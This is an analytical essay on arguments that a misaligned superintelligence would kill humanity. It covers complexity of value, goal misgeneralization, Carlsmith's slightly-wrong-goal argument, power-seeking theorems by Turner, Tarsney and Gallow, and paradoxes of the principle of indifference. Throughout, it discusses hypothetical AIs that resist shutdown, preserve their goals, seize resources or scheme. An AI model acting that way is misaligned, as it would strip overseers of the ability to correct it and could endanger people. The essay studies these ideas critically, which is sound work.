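These examples concern whether the future is worth having, which is a separate question from whether anyone survives. People might live on for millions of years in a dull and repetitive world. Yudkowsky says he would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings who look nothing like us, which need not include any humans. The mind without boredom would be lethal because it would fill all the space it could reach with its favourite experience. An otherwise identical mind that wanted only one planet's worth of that experience might leave us alone.

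The complexity of value bears more directly on premise 2, because it suggests a way of measuring how rare survivable goals are. Write every goal as a string of bits in some fixed language, and give a goal whose shortest description has length $\ell$ a weight proportional to $2^{-\ell}$. Each additional bit halves the weight, just as each additional toss of a coin halves the chance of getting a particular sequence of heads and tails. If a survivable goal takes 20 more bits to specify than a typical one, the ratio of their weights is

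$$2^{-20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576},$$

or about one millionth.

That figure compares one survivable goal with one typical goal. Premise 2 is about all the survivable goals together, and there may be many. If there were a thousand survivable goals for every typical one, each 20 bits longer, their combined share would be about one thousandth.

The 20 bits are also only an assumption. Adding a clause such as "but leave the people of Earth alone" can turn a lethal goal into a survivable one. If the clause always adds 20 bits, the amended goals together have about a millionth of the weight of the originals. If the language has short words for these ideas, the clause might add only three bits, and the ratio would be one eighth. The ratio therefore depends on how briefly the language can refer to people and their welfare.

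The *IABIED Book Review* includes critics' argument that a language model's internal "language" can describe human values briefly, because those values are everywhere in the text it learns from and can't be very complicated if almost everyone in a society understands them. This is a reasonable point against a large number like 20. But a compact concept of people also shortens the descriptions of goals that involve people in unpleasant ways. Nobody has shown, either, that training picks goals in proportion to $2^{-\ell}$.

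### A random draw and a missed aim

If an AI's goal were drawn at random, our chance of survival would be the total probability of the goals we could survive. If that were one in a million, we would almost certainly die. The *IABIED Book Review* uses this idea to explain how Yudkowsky and Soares can be so confident about something so unpredictable. You can be nearly certain that your lottery ticket will lose without knowing which ticket will win. Critics object that ignorance doesn't justify treating all goals as equally likely.

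The missed aim is different. The review also describes AI alignment, the attempt to give an AI the goals its developers intend, as a small target combined with poor aim, and compares it to landing a rocket on the Moon. Developers who miss a good goal may still land near it. Imagine a poor darts player whose horizontal and vertical errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance of hitting a round target of radius $r$ is

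$$1 - e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

The player hits the target 39% of the time if $r$ equals $\sigma$, 86% if $r$ is twice $\sigma$, and only 0.5% if $r$ is a tenth of $\sigma$. The size of the wall does not appear in the formula. Similarly, when developers aim for a goal and miss, the danger depends on how large their errors are compared with the largest error people could survive, not on how wide the range of possible goals is or whether most of them are lethal.

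Small experiments show that training can give an AI the wrong goal. The review describes one in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that was always at the end of the level in a video game called CoinRun. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked it up. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. These goals were hardly random, since each was closely connected to what the system had done in training.

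Yudkowsky and Soares expect much stranger results from a more powerful AI. In their book, they imagine a company that wants to charge its users more, so it trains a chatbot called Mink to delight them. People enjoy sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, because they evolved a taste for sugar when there was no sucralose. Mink might similarly prefer some conversation that never came up in training. Once it was powerful enough to get what it liked best, it might replace its users with puppets that recite gibberish.

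*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical essay, summarises the book's argument in a way that again treats the AI's goals as a random draw. In this summary, the AI follows instructions at first, then swerves towards one of a huge number of unforeseeable destinations, the vast majority of which are incompatible with our survival. In the darts analogy, the aim is so bad that the dart could land anywhere on the wall. The claim that most goals are lethal then matters again, but only under the strong assumption that training misses this wildly.

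The essay replies that developers don't have to reach the final target in one attempt. They could first build an AI that reliably follows instructions on research projects lasting about a year, then direct it to build a somewhat more capable and more trustworthy successor, and repeat the process. A commenter objected that this assumes someone can tell whether each successor really is more trustworthy. The author accepts that early systems might already be scheming, but sees no reason to be confident that they will be.

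### When a goal is slightly wrong

In his essay *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith sets out an argument that a small error in an AI's goal is enough to destroy everything of value. If so, making the error smaller offers little comfort. Let $U$ measure what people really want and let $V$ be a slightly different goal that an AI has acquired. Among familiar options, those that score well on $V$ also score well on $U$. A very powerful agent searches through a far larger set of options, including bizarre ones, where a high $V$ no longer goes with a high $U$. The option with the highest $V$ may then be no better for us than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to anybody. Yudkowsky has similarly claimed that if you start changing an imaginary 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of the resulting future falls rapidly.

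Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why the connection would break down. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose $V = U + E$, where the error $E$ is independent of $U$, and suppose that $U$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $E$ also follows a bell curve with mean 0, and its standard deviation is $s$, then the expected true value of an option that scores $v$ is

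$$\frac{v}{1+s^2}.$$

With $s = 0.1$, the expected true value is about 99% of the score, however high the score is, so hard optimisation of the wrong goal does almost as well as it appears to. But if the error has a heavy tail, so that huge errors are much more common than huge true values, nearly all of the most extreme scores will be due to error, and the expected true value of those options falls back to around zero. Both kinds of error could look equally small on everyday options, so we can't tell which kind we have from an AI's good behaviour in ordinary situations.

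The argument may also prove too much, because people's values differ too. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with blissful experiences that have no contact with reality, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about many everyday choices, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might empty it of life to prevent suffering. If slight differences in values are always disastrous under extreme optimisation, most of us should fear one another about as much as an AI that only wants to make paperclips.

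Some people would be dangerous with that much power. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* mentions a seemingly kind college friend who said that, if he could, he would kill everyone and replace them with matter optimised for pleasure. But Carlsmith thinks a great many people would bring about something much better than paperclips, and in particular would not kill everyone. If so, a difference in values need not be lethal, and we need to know what kind of difference it is.

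Thorstad makes the same point with a milder example, a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Such a system would be misaligned, but not obviously a threat to humanity. He describes two errors that would be more serious. In catastrophic underweighting, the system gives far too little importance to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, the system values something else so strongly that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the harm.

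The tea example could become a case of swamping. Suppose the system values each cup at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at minus a quadrillion. It would then prefer to seize control if doing so led to more than a quadrillion extra cups. If its interest in tea levels off after the first trillion cups, the extra tea can never outweigh the disempowerment. A small error is therefore much safer in a value that levels off than in one that grows without limit. Even the more dangerous system would want to keep people around, at least if it still required that people drink the tea.

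Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors as bad as these. He argues that as systems learn from a wider range of situations, their goals can go wrong in fewer ways, and that many of the known failures involve very simple agents. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, what it would do if it were a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give people tumours and explained why that would be wrong. This is good evidence that the model understood the limits of the request, but weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had the power, because a system can know what people want without caring about it.

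### Would a slight concern be enough?

An AI with mostly alien goals might still spare us if it cared about people a little. Sparing us could be very cheap. The earth intercepts roughly one two-billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that could collect all the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving us our share. Suppose the AI values the best use of all the resources within its reach at 1, and places an additional value $\varepsilon$ on human survival. If leaving us alone costs it $c$ on the same scale, it spares us when

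$$\varepsilon > c.$$

If sparing people meant losing only sunlight, and each unit of sunlight were equally useful to the AI, an $\varepsilon$ of one billionth would be enough. The AI could lose more than sunlight, because people might interfere with its plans or build a rival. However, a sufficiently powerful AI could presumably prevent this without killing anyone.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares accepts part of this reasoning. Horses have lost most of their economic uses but are still around because some people enjoy having them. An AI that enjoyed having people around would not kill us either, as long as it liked us better than any puppets it could make from our atoms. Soares thinks getting an AI to care about us in this way is a hard problem that nobody knows how to solve.

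Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI would probably not care about us at all. On If Anyone Builds It, they tell a story about birds who believe that a nest should contain a prime number of stones. One bird suggests that rich, spacefaring aliens would surely devote a tiny fraction of their wealth to getting the birds' nests right. Another replies that correct nests aren't anywhere on the aliens' list of priorities, and she is even less hopeful about a machine that the aliens might create by accident. In the notation above, her claim is that $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero, so it makes no difference how small $c$ is.

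Another page on the same website, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, allows that an AI might end up with some slightly human-like preferences, but argues that most such preferences would not give us even a slightly nice future. Alignment is not a single scale, so an AI that behaves nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, and it may have no inclination to set aside a share of the universe for us. For example, it might have learned to like hearing that it has been helpful, and a puppet that repeats this all day could satisfy that preference better than a person would.

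The birds' story is convincing when applied to aliens whose history had nothing to do with nests. It would also be convincing for an AI whose goal was chosen at random, since people are only one of countless things a goal could be about. But developers train AIs on enormous amounts of human writing and reward them for pleasing people. If developers try to make an AI care about people and fail, it would be rather surprising if the AI didn't care about people at all. More plausibly, it would care about something that is close to human welfare but that a powerful agent could obtain without any humans.

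## What theorems about randomly chosen goals show

The claim that an indifferent AI would be lethal depends on instrumental convergence, and several researchers have tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence mathematically. They assume they know nothing about an agent's goal, treat it as a random draw, and work out which actions it would probably favour. The critics discussed below mostly accept the proofs but dispute what they imply for an AI whose goal comes from training.

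### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any cost

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would help an agent achieve its goal across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Later writers added power.

An agent may be unlikely to pursue something even if it would help the agent achieve its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might well fail. Some people have told him that such costs would be much lower for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says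 this is already assuming something about the agent's desires. His reply seems only half right, because a more capable agent would also fail less often, whatever it wanted.

Thorstad's question of degree adds a third claim to establish. The three claims, each harder to establish than the one before, are that power would be useful for most goals, that most agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to a catastrophic degree. The argument for extinction needs the third.

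Even the claim about usefulness is open to question. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin reconstructs Bostrom's reasoning in two steps. An agent has a reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, and acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal. The second step depends on what it means to promote a goal. On one kind of account, an action promotes a goal by making its achievement more likely. On another, the action has to fit the goal in some way. Sharadin argues that neither account supports the second step, and that accepting either one undermines the frightening conclusion.

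The first kind of account could cause trouble because "more likely" needs a comparison. Suppose an AI's goal is to obtain a trillion digits of pi. Its chance of success is 10% if it does nothing, 99% if it rents some computers, and 60% if it tries to seize every computer on earth. Seizing the computers promotes the goal compared with doing nothing but hinders it compared with renting. An agent can also have a reason to do one thing and a better reason to do another.

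Sharadin also notes that philosophers have used the same style of argument to reach much nicer conclusions. John Rawls held that any reasonable person would want certain goods, whatever else they wanted from life, and used this to argue for principles of justice. On one common reading, Kant argued that we all sometimes need help to achieve our ends, so we all have a reason to want a world in which people help each other. Convergence on the same means is therefore not alarming in itself.

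### Counting goals by swapping rewards

The best-known proof comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which is a finite set of states together with actions that move the agent between them, sometimes by chance. A reward function $R$ gives each state a number. The agent collects the reward of every state it visits, but later rewards count for less, so its total is

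$$R(s_0) + \gamma R(s_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2) + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. An agent with $\gamma$ near 0 cares about little beyond the next state, and one with $\gamma$ near 1 is very patient. A policy tells the agent what to do in each state, and an optimal policy gets the highest expected total. Call that highest total $V^*_R(s)$ when the agent starts from state $s$.

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging the best achievable total over many reward functions, with two adjustments:

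$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't influence. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average draw. An agent that can stay where it is or settle in one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

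These numbers depend on the distribution of rewards. To get a result that does not, the paper takes any reward function and considers all its permutations, which assign the same values to the states in a different order. It says that "most" reward functions favour one option over another if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first option as favour the second.

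A small case shows how this works. A patient agent can go straight to any of three end states, where it will stay for ever. One is shutdown ($S$) and the others are $A$ and $B$. If the three rewards are all different, there are six possible rankings from best to worst: $SAB$, $SBA$, $ASB$, $BSA$, $ABS$ and $BAS$. Shutdown is best in two of them, so the agent avoids it in the other four. If there are $n$ alternatives to shutdown, there are $(n+1)!$ rankings, and shutdown comes first in $n!$ of them. The fraction is

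$$\frac{n!}{(n+1)!} = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

or 1% with 99 alternatives.

The general proof pairs reward functions. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and the options on the right include a copy of those on the left, meaning that renaming some states would turn every left-hand option into a right-hand one. For any reward function that makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states gives one that makes right better. Left can therefore never be better under a majority of a reward function's permutations. Turner and colleagues use a related argument to show that, when an agent maximises its long-run average reward, most reward functions make it better to avoid any given end state and end up somewhere else. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as an end state, so under most reward functions the agent does better by avoiding it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying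 immediately leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of final situations within reach. Staying alive is better under most reward functions over the game's states, even though most of them look nothing like the usual score.

The agent's patience matters because an agent with $\gamma = 0$ considers only the next state's reward. If rewards are independent draws from one distribution, a state that opens up many possibilities is no more likely than a dead end to have the highest reward.

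*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, strengthens the result. In one toy environment, the original theorem guaranteed that at least half the permutations favour avoiding shutdown, and the new one raises this to at least three quarters. The tendency is stronger in environments with more symmetries, and Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately. They also no longer assume that the agent is optimal. They assume only that changing some parameter, such as its reward function, could redirect its choices towards many different outcomes.

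Even in the model, the move that leads to more power is not always optimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to only 2/3, but the first is optimal for just a third of reward functions because it is a detour for the rest. They prove that, under certain conditions, most reward functions favour keeping options open. They extrapolate from their results to conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say that nobody yet understands when seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else. They add that giving every permutation equal weight is a choice, and that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. Going from "most permutations" to "probably" therefore requires a premise about how real goals come about.

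### Options that contain other options

Other theorems don't use Markov decision processes. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes a position by the set of lotteries an agent could bring about from it, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. He makes only weak assumptions about the distribution from which the agent's goal is drawn. It must treat all outcomes alike, give some probability to every region of the space of goals, and give zero probability to complete indifference between outcomes. The value of one outcome may depend on the value of another.

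If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the second's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk to do so. This supports part of Bostrom's list. An agent that survives could presumably do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed, so survival removes none of its options. This reasoning involves some idealisation, but it doesn't require swapping rewards between states.

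Real choices are rarely so neat, because most actions add some options and remove others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent is more likely to choose. A version of his example has four possible outcomes. Position 1 lets the agent rule out one outcome, after which the other three are equally likely. Position 2 lets it pick one outcome and raise its probability to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the last at 0 expects 1 from position 1 and only 5/6 from position 2. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects 1/3 from position 1 and 1/2 from position 2. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on how many outcomes the agent likes, and we don't know that if we don't know its goal.

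The theorems are more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such power is attractive for almost any goal, unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it. The theorems predict much less in a crowded world where even the strongest agents can control only a little.

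One agent's power also does not always come at another's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so meek that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to one another, as would presumably be true of people and an AI with a lethal goal. Tarsney does not claim that real AIs will have random goals, and he allows that training might reliably make them averse to seeking power.

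### Gallow's random desires

Gallow grants Bostrom more than most critics do. He supposes that a superintelligent agent called Sia has desires and that, without careful planning, we should think of them as a random sample from all possible desires. He then asks what she would do.

He represents her desires by a scoring function $U$ over possible worlds. Each world's score has the same expected value $\mu$, is as likely to exceed $\mu$ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount, and is independent of every other world's score. Sia chooses whatever has the highest expected score. When she compares two one-off actions $A$ and $B$, the difference between their expected scores is

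$$\sum_w \big[P(w \mid A) - P(w \mid B)\big]\,\big(U(w)-\mu\big).$$

This is a weighted sum of independent quantities that are each symmetric around zero, so the sum is also symmetric around zero and is as likely to be positive as negative. So Sia is just as likely to prefer $A$ to $B$ as $B$ to $A$, whatever the actions are.

Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. But Gallow's result supports a bid for world domination no more than it supports any harmless alternative. Sia will also usually have more than two options, and with three or more, Gallow finds some biases.

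The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose that the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected score of $A$ then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_w P(w \mid A)^2}.$$

This equals $\sigma$ if $A$ leads to one world for certain, and half of that if $A$ is equally likely to lead to any of four. An action with a wider spread of possible scores is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The effect can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, Sia picks them about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. In general, if there are $n$ actions and Sia may care about which one she takes, she has at least a $1/2^{n-1}$ chance of choosing each one.

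Sia also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or change them in a way that guarantees she chooses $a$. If she cares only about which of the two she gets, changing her desires is never better, and it is worse whenever she now prefers $b$. If she also cares whether her desires change, she has three worlds to compare: keeping and getting $a$, keeping and getting $b$, and changing and getting $a$. When their scores are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

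The last bias is towards actions that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes and their values are independent draws from one distribution, the first is the best only one time in ten, so she will probably wait. The arithmetic is much the same as in the shutdown case. Gallow shows that the bias exists whether Sia commits to a plan in advance or decides afresh at each stage, though for different reasons.

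Gallow does not find a general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources. If Sia enhances her mind, she might leave more to chance, because she can't foresee what she will choose afterwards. The bias towards having more choices later can also work against survival. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if she survives. The bias makes her more likely to pull the trigger. It is also not obvious that killing everyone would leave her with more choices, because other agents tend to force more decisions on her. Gallow concludes that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly, at best.

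One objection to this conclusion is that Gallow treats Sia's desires about different worlds as independent. On his assumptions, learning that Sia loves a world with a trillion paperclips would tell us nothing about how she feels about a world with a trillion and one. But goals are usually about features that many worlds share, so similar worlds should get similar scores. With this correction, Sia would still be equally likely to prefer either of two one-off actions, as long as every goal is as likely as the goal that reverses all its preferences. The case for acquiring resources would become stronger, however. Suppose Sia can have $a$ now, or gather resources that will let her choose between $a$ and $b$. If she cares only about what she ends up with, gathering resources is never worse and sometimes better. If her score for $a$ after gathering resources is unrelated to her score for $a$ now,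 she is choosing among three independently scored outcomes, and she gathers resources only two thirds of the time.

Gallow's decision problems also leave out later actions that matter. The safe option in the roulette game looks unattractive because nothing happens after it. A real agent that put down the gun would still have the rest of its life to plan, and adding those choices could reverse the bias. Similarly, a one-off choice about whether to seize resources leaves out everything the agent could do with them. Gallow accepts that his results depend on which decisions Sia faces, and says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to decisions. So he has shown that random desires do not guarantee Bostrom's list, but they could still favour much of it in the situations a powerful AI would actually face.

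### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues. The first is that it supports the wrong premise. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which would help explain why people could not stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but it does not show that an AI would try. Power in the theorem's sense means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales or benefit humanity would seek it too. Thorstad is right that seeking power in this sense falls short of catastrophe. Still, an AI that resisted shutdown would be a serious problem even if it had no wish to disempower people, because its developers would have trouble correcting their other mistakes.

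His second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going in. If eight dream states replace $S$ in the small case above, a dream state is best in eight rankings out of ten, whereas shutdown was best in one out of three.

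Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorem have two possible replies, both bad. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers can solve the problem by telling their AIs about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second reply, but defenders who give it abandon the way of counting options that made shutdown look unattractive. If eight similar dreams count as roughly one option, defenders have to explain why the alternatives to shutdown count as many.

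This is a strong objection to counting permutations, but a weaker one to Tarsney's argument about survival. If an agent could count sheep whenever it liked outside Dreamland, going in would give it nothing new, however many sheep there were. An AI that wanted paperclips would also have an obvious reason to stay out, since Dreamland has none. But that reason depends on an assumption about what the AI wants, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such an assumption.

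Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. Suppose he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, which he values at −150 and −500, only six of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers would make helping her the best option. Yet having these extra options would not make him much more likely to commit a crime. In the same way, an AI whose values favour shutdown need not be lucky to have them, even if most permutations of those values favour something else.

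In terms of probability, if $g$ ranges over the goals that training might produce, then

$$P(\text{avoids shutdown} \mid \text{training}) = \sum_g P(g \mid \text{training})\;P(\text{avoids shutdown} \mid g).$$

The theorems are about the second factor. Counting permutations determines the first factor only if training is equally likely to produce each one. In the case with three end states, four of the six rankings would lead the agent to avoid shutdown. If training had a 95% chance of producing one of the other two rankings, there would be only a 5% chance that the agent avoids shutdown.

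Thorstad also makes an assumption about training, though a more optimistic one. He expects that a superintelligence would need far less than perfect moral learning and training data to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. He may be right, but an agent can reach that conclusion and not care. Neither the theorem nor the story of the old lady shows whether training will make it care.

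### Turner's change of mind

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the theorem as support for the claim that highly intelligent agents will tend to seek power. In it, Turner also promises to extend the theory from optimal policies to policies learned in practice. Turner later became one of the sharpest critics of this line of work, regretting the thousands of hours misdirected into power-seeking theorems and joking that writing two papers on irrelevant counting arguments had made him an expert on them.

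Turner mainly objects to how the original theorem treats reward. The theorem describes an agent that does whatever earns the most reward, so a different reward function means a different goal. But in modern reinforcement learning, as with the trash-grabbing robot, reward mainly controls how strongly each update changes the network, which may end up pursuing something else or nothing in particular. Even if we knew that seeking power was optimal under most reward functions, we would still need to know what kind of network results from training with a given one. Turner has also criticised attempts to predict what a network will learn by counting the functions it could learn.

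Turner has not disowned the mathematics and is still proud of the first paper within its scope. Turner thinks the second paper is more likely to apply to real systems, because it does not assume optimal behaviour, and it covers agents that make decisions based on, for example, how many diamonds will result. Applying it to a particular AI would still require evidence that training had produced such an agent, and that a modest change in the training could have directed it toward many other outcomes instead.

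## The principle of indifference and its paradoxes

The theorem of Turner and colleagues gets from "most permutations" to "probably" only with a premise about how likely each goal is. The principle of indifference would supply one. Under this principle, we give all goals the same probability if we have no reason to expect one rather than another, and we can then work out probabilities by counting goals.

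### Equally possible cases

The principle of indifference is nearly as old as the mathematics of probability. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all possible cases, provided the cases are ones "we are equally uncertain of". Three of a die's six faces are even, so the chance of rolling an even number is 3/6. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present name in 1921, although he was critical of it.

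According to the encyclopedia, the definition risks being circular, because it is hard to say what "equally possible" means other than "equally probable". Keynes's version avoids the phrase by requiring only that there be no known reason to favour one alternative. But we rarely know nothing about the alternatives. Most people who bet on a coin, for example, have seen plenty of coins. More often we have some evidence and judge it to be evenly balanced, which already looks like a judgement about probabilities.

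The principle works very well for dice because, as Norton observes in *Problems for Probability*, we make them perfect cubes and roll them vigorously so that each face comes up equally often. The philosopher Jill North generalizes from such cases in *An empirical approach to symmetry and probability*, arguing that reasoning from symmetry succeeds for empirical reasons and that no principle known in advance of experience obliges us to treat symmetrical outcomes as equally likely.

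Suppose you know that somebody has loaded a die so heavily that it nearly always lands on the same face, but you don't know which face. You have no more reason to expect one face than another, so 1/6 is a sensible probability for a six on the first roll. But 1/6 is almost certain to be badly wrong as a forecast of how often sixes will come up in the next thousand rolls. The principle can at best describe what we know. If training nearly always produces the same kind of goal, equal probabilities might express our ignorance of which kind it is, but they wouldn't describe how often training produces each kind.

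### Chords and cubes

In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that seems to have several correct answers. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle of radius $R$. Someone randomly draws a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

One way to pick a chord is to pick its two ends. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first end, its corners cut the circumference into three equal arcs. The chord is longer than a side exactly when its other end falls on the arc opposite that corner. If every point of the circumference is equally likely, the probability that the chord is longer than a side is 1/3.

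Another way is to pick the chord's distance from the centre. Chords closer to the centre are longer, and the sides of the triangle are at a distance of $R/2$, so the chord is longer than a side if its distance is less than $R/2$. If all distances from 0 to $R$ are equally likely, the probability is 1/2.

One can also pick the chord's midpoint. Every point inside the circle, apart from the centre, is the midpoint of exactly one chord, and the chord is longer than a side if this point lies within $R/2$ of the centre. If the midpoint is equally likely to fall anywhere in the circle, the probability is the ratio of two areas:

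$$\frac{\pi (R/2)^2}{\pi R^2} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Each calculation assigns equal probability to equal ranges of a quantity we know nothing about. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed, so the three answers were neither correct nor false.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory needs less geometry. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. What is the chance that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot? If all lengths are equally likely, it is 1/2. But a cube with a side of half a foot has faces of a quarter of a square foot and a volume of an eighth of a cubic foot. If all face areas are equally likely, the answer is 1/4, and if all volumes are, it is 1/8. In general, if the $k$-th power of the length is uniformly distributed, the probability is

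$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k.$$

We have no more information about the length than about the volume, so the principle seems to require us to assign the same event a probability of both 1/2 and 1/8.

This happens not only with continuous quantities but also when there are only a few cases to count. Suppose two particles can each be in either of two states, and we want to know how likely they are to be in the same one. If we keep track of which particle is where, there are four arrangements, and the particles share a state in two of them, so the answer is 1/2. If we record only how many particles are in each state, there are three arrangements, and the answer is 2/3. If two particles can never share a state, the answer is 0. Nobody could have worked out from the principle of indifference which way of counting is right for real particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the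 second is right for photons and the third for electrons, while the first isn't right for any known particle.

### Counting goals

The same reasoning can be applied to goals. Either a future AI will be friendly, meaning that it wants people to flourish, or it won't, so the principle gives friendliness a probability of 1/2. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* notes that this method would give any event a probability of 1/2.

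If we list a thousand things that an AI might maximise, such as paperclips, titanium cubes, digits of pi and human flourishing, the principle of indifference gives human flourishing a probability of 1/1000. We could instead divide human flourishing into a thousand varieties, some with more music and some with more sport, and group every other goal under "something else". The probability that the AI maximises some form of human flourishing is then 1000/1001, even though we have learned nothing new about the AI.

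A believer in the counting argument could reply that some of these lists are sillier than others. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, discusses a playing card in a stranger's pocket. There are 52 possible cards, so the chance that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. One could also say that the card is a three, a four or something else, and that a four is either a club or not, which gives

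$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

Hardly anybody finds 1/6 as convincing as 1/52. Perhaps 1/1000 is similarly more reasonable than 1/2 for a friendly AI.

This is a good reason not to trust the 1/2, but a weaker reason to trust the 1/1000. A pack has 52 cards however anyone describes it, whereas the choice to list a thousand goals was arbitrary. With ten thousand goals the answer would be 1/10,000, unless the additions included human health, human knowledge or other friendly goals.

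Letting the list go on for ever doesn't help. Suppose each goal on an endless list has the same probability $p$. If $p$ is greater than zero, enough goals will have a total probability of more than 1. If $p$ is zero, the standard rules of probability make the total zero as well:

$$p + p + p + \dots = \begin{cases}\infty & \text{if } p > 0\\ 0 & \text{if } p = 0.\end{cases}$$

If every goal on an infinite list had the same probability, the probabilities could not sum to 1, so there is no uniform distribution over the list. Any distribution must give some goals more probability than others. For example, some finite set of goals must have at least 99% of the probability, though that set may contain millions of goals.

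We could try to avoid this by giving equal weight to the first $N$ goals and letting $N$ grow, but the result depends on the order of the list. If every friendly goal is followed by nine unfriendly ones, the friendly share approaches 1/10. Because there are infinitely many of both kinds, we can rearrange the same goals so that they alternate, and the share then approaches 1/2. Some mathematicians would drop the rule that the probability of an infinite list equals the sum of its members' probabilities. That allows every goal to have a probability of zero while the whole list has a probability of 1, but it doesn't determine which order, if any, gives the correct friendly share.

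The principle of indifference is also hard to apply to scoring functions. If there are $n$ possible worlds, a scoring function is a list of $n$ numbers, or a point in an $n$-dimensional space. The volume of this space is infinite, so equal weights for equal volumes can't add up to 1. Many points also represent the same goal, because doubling every score leaves an agent's choices unchanged.

We can deal with the infinite volume by requiring every score to lie between 0 and 1 and drawing the scores independently and uniformly. Every world is then equally likely to be the AI's favourite. If people survive in one of ten worlds, the chance that the favourite has people in it is 1/10. But if we divide each of the other nine worlds into a hundred according to how the rubble is arranged, the chance drops to 1/901. If we also divide the inhabited world into 8,100 versions according to what people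 eat for breakfast, the chance rises to 9/10.

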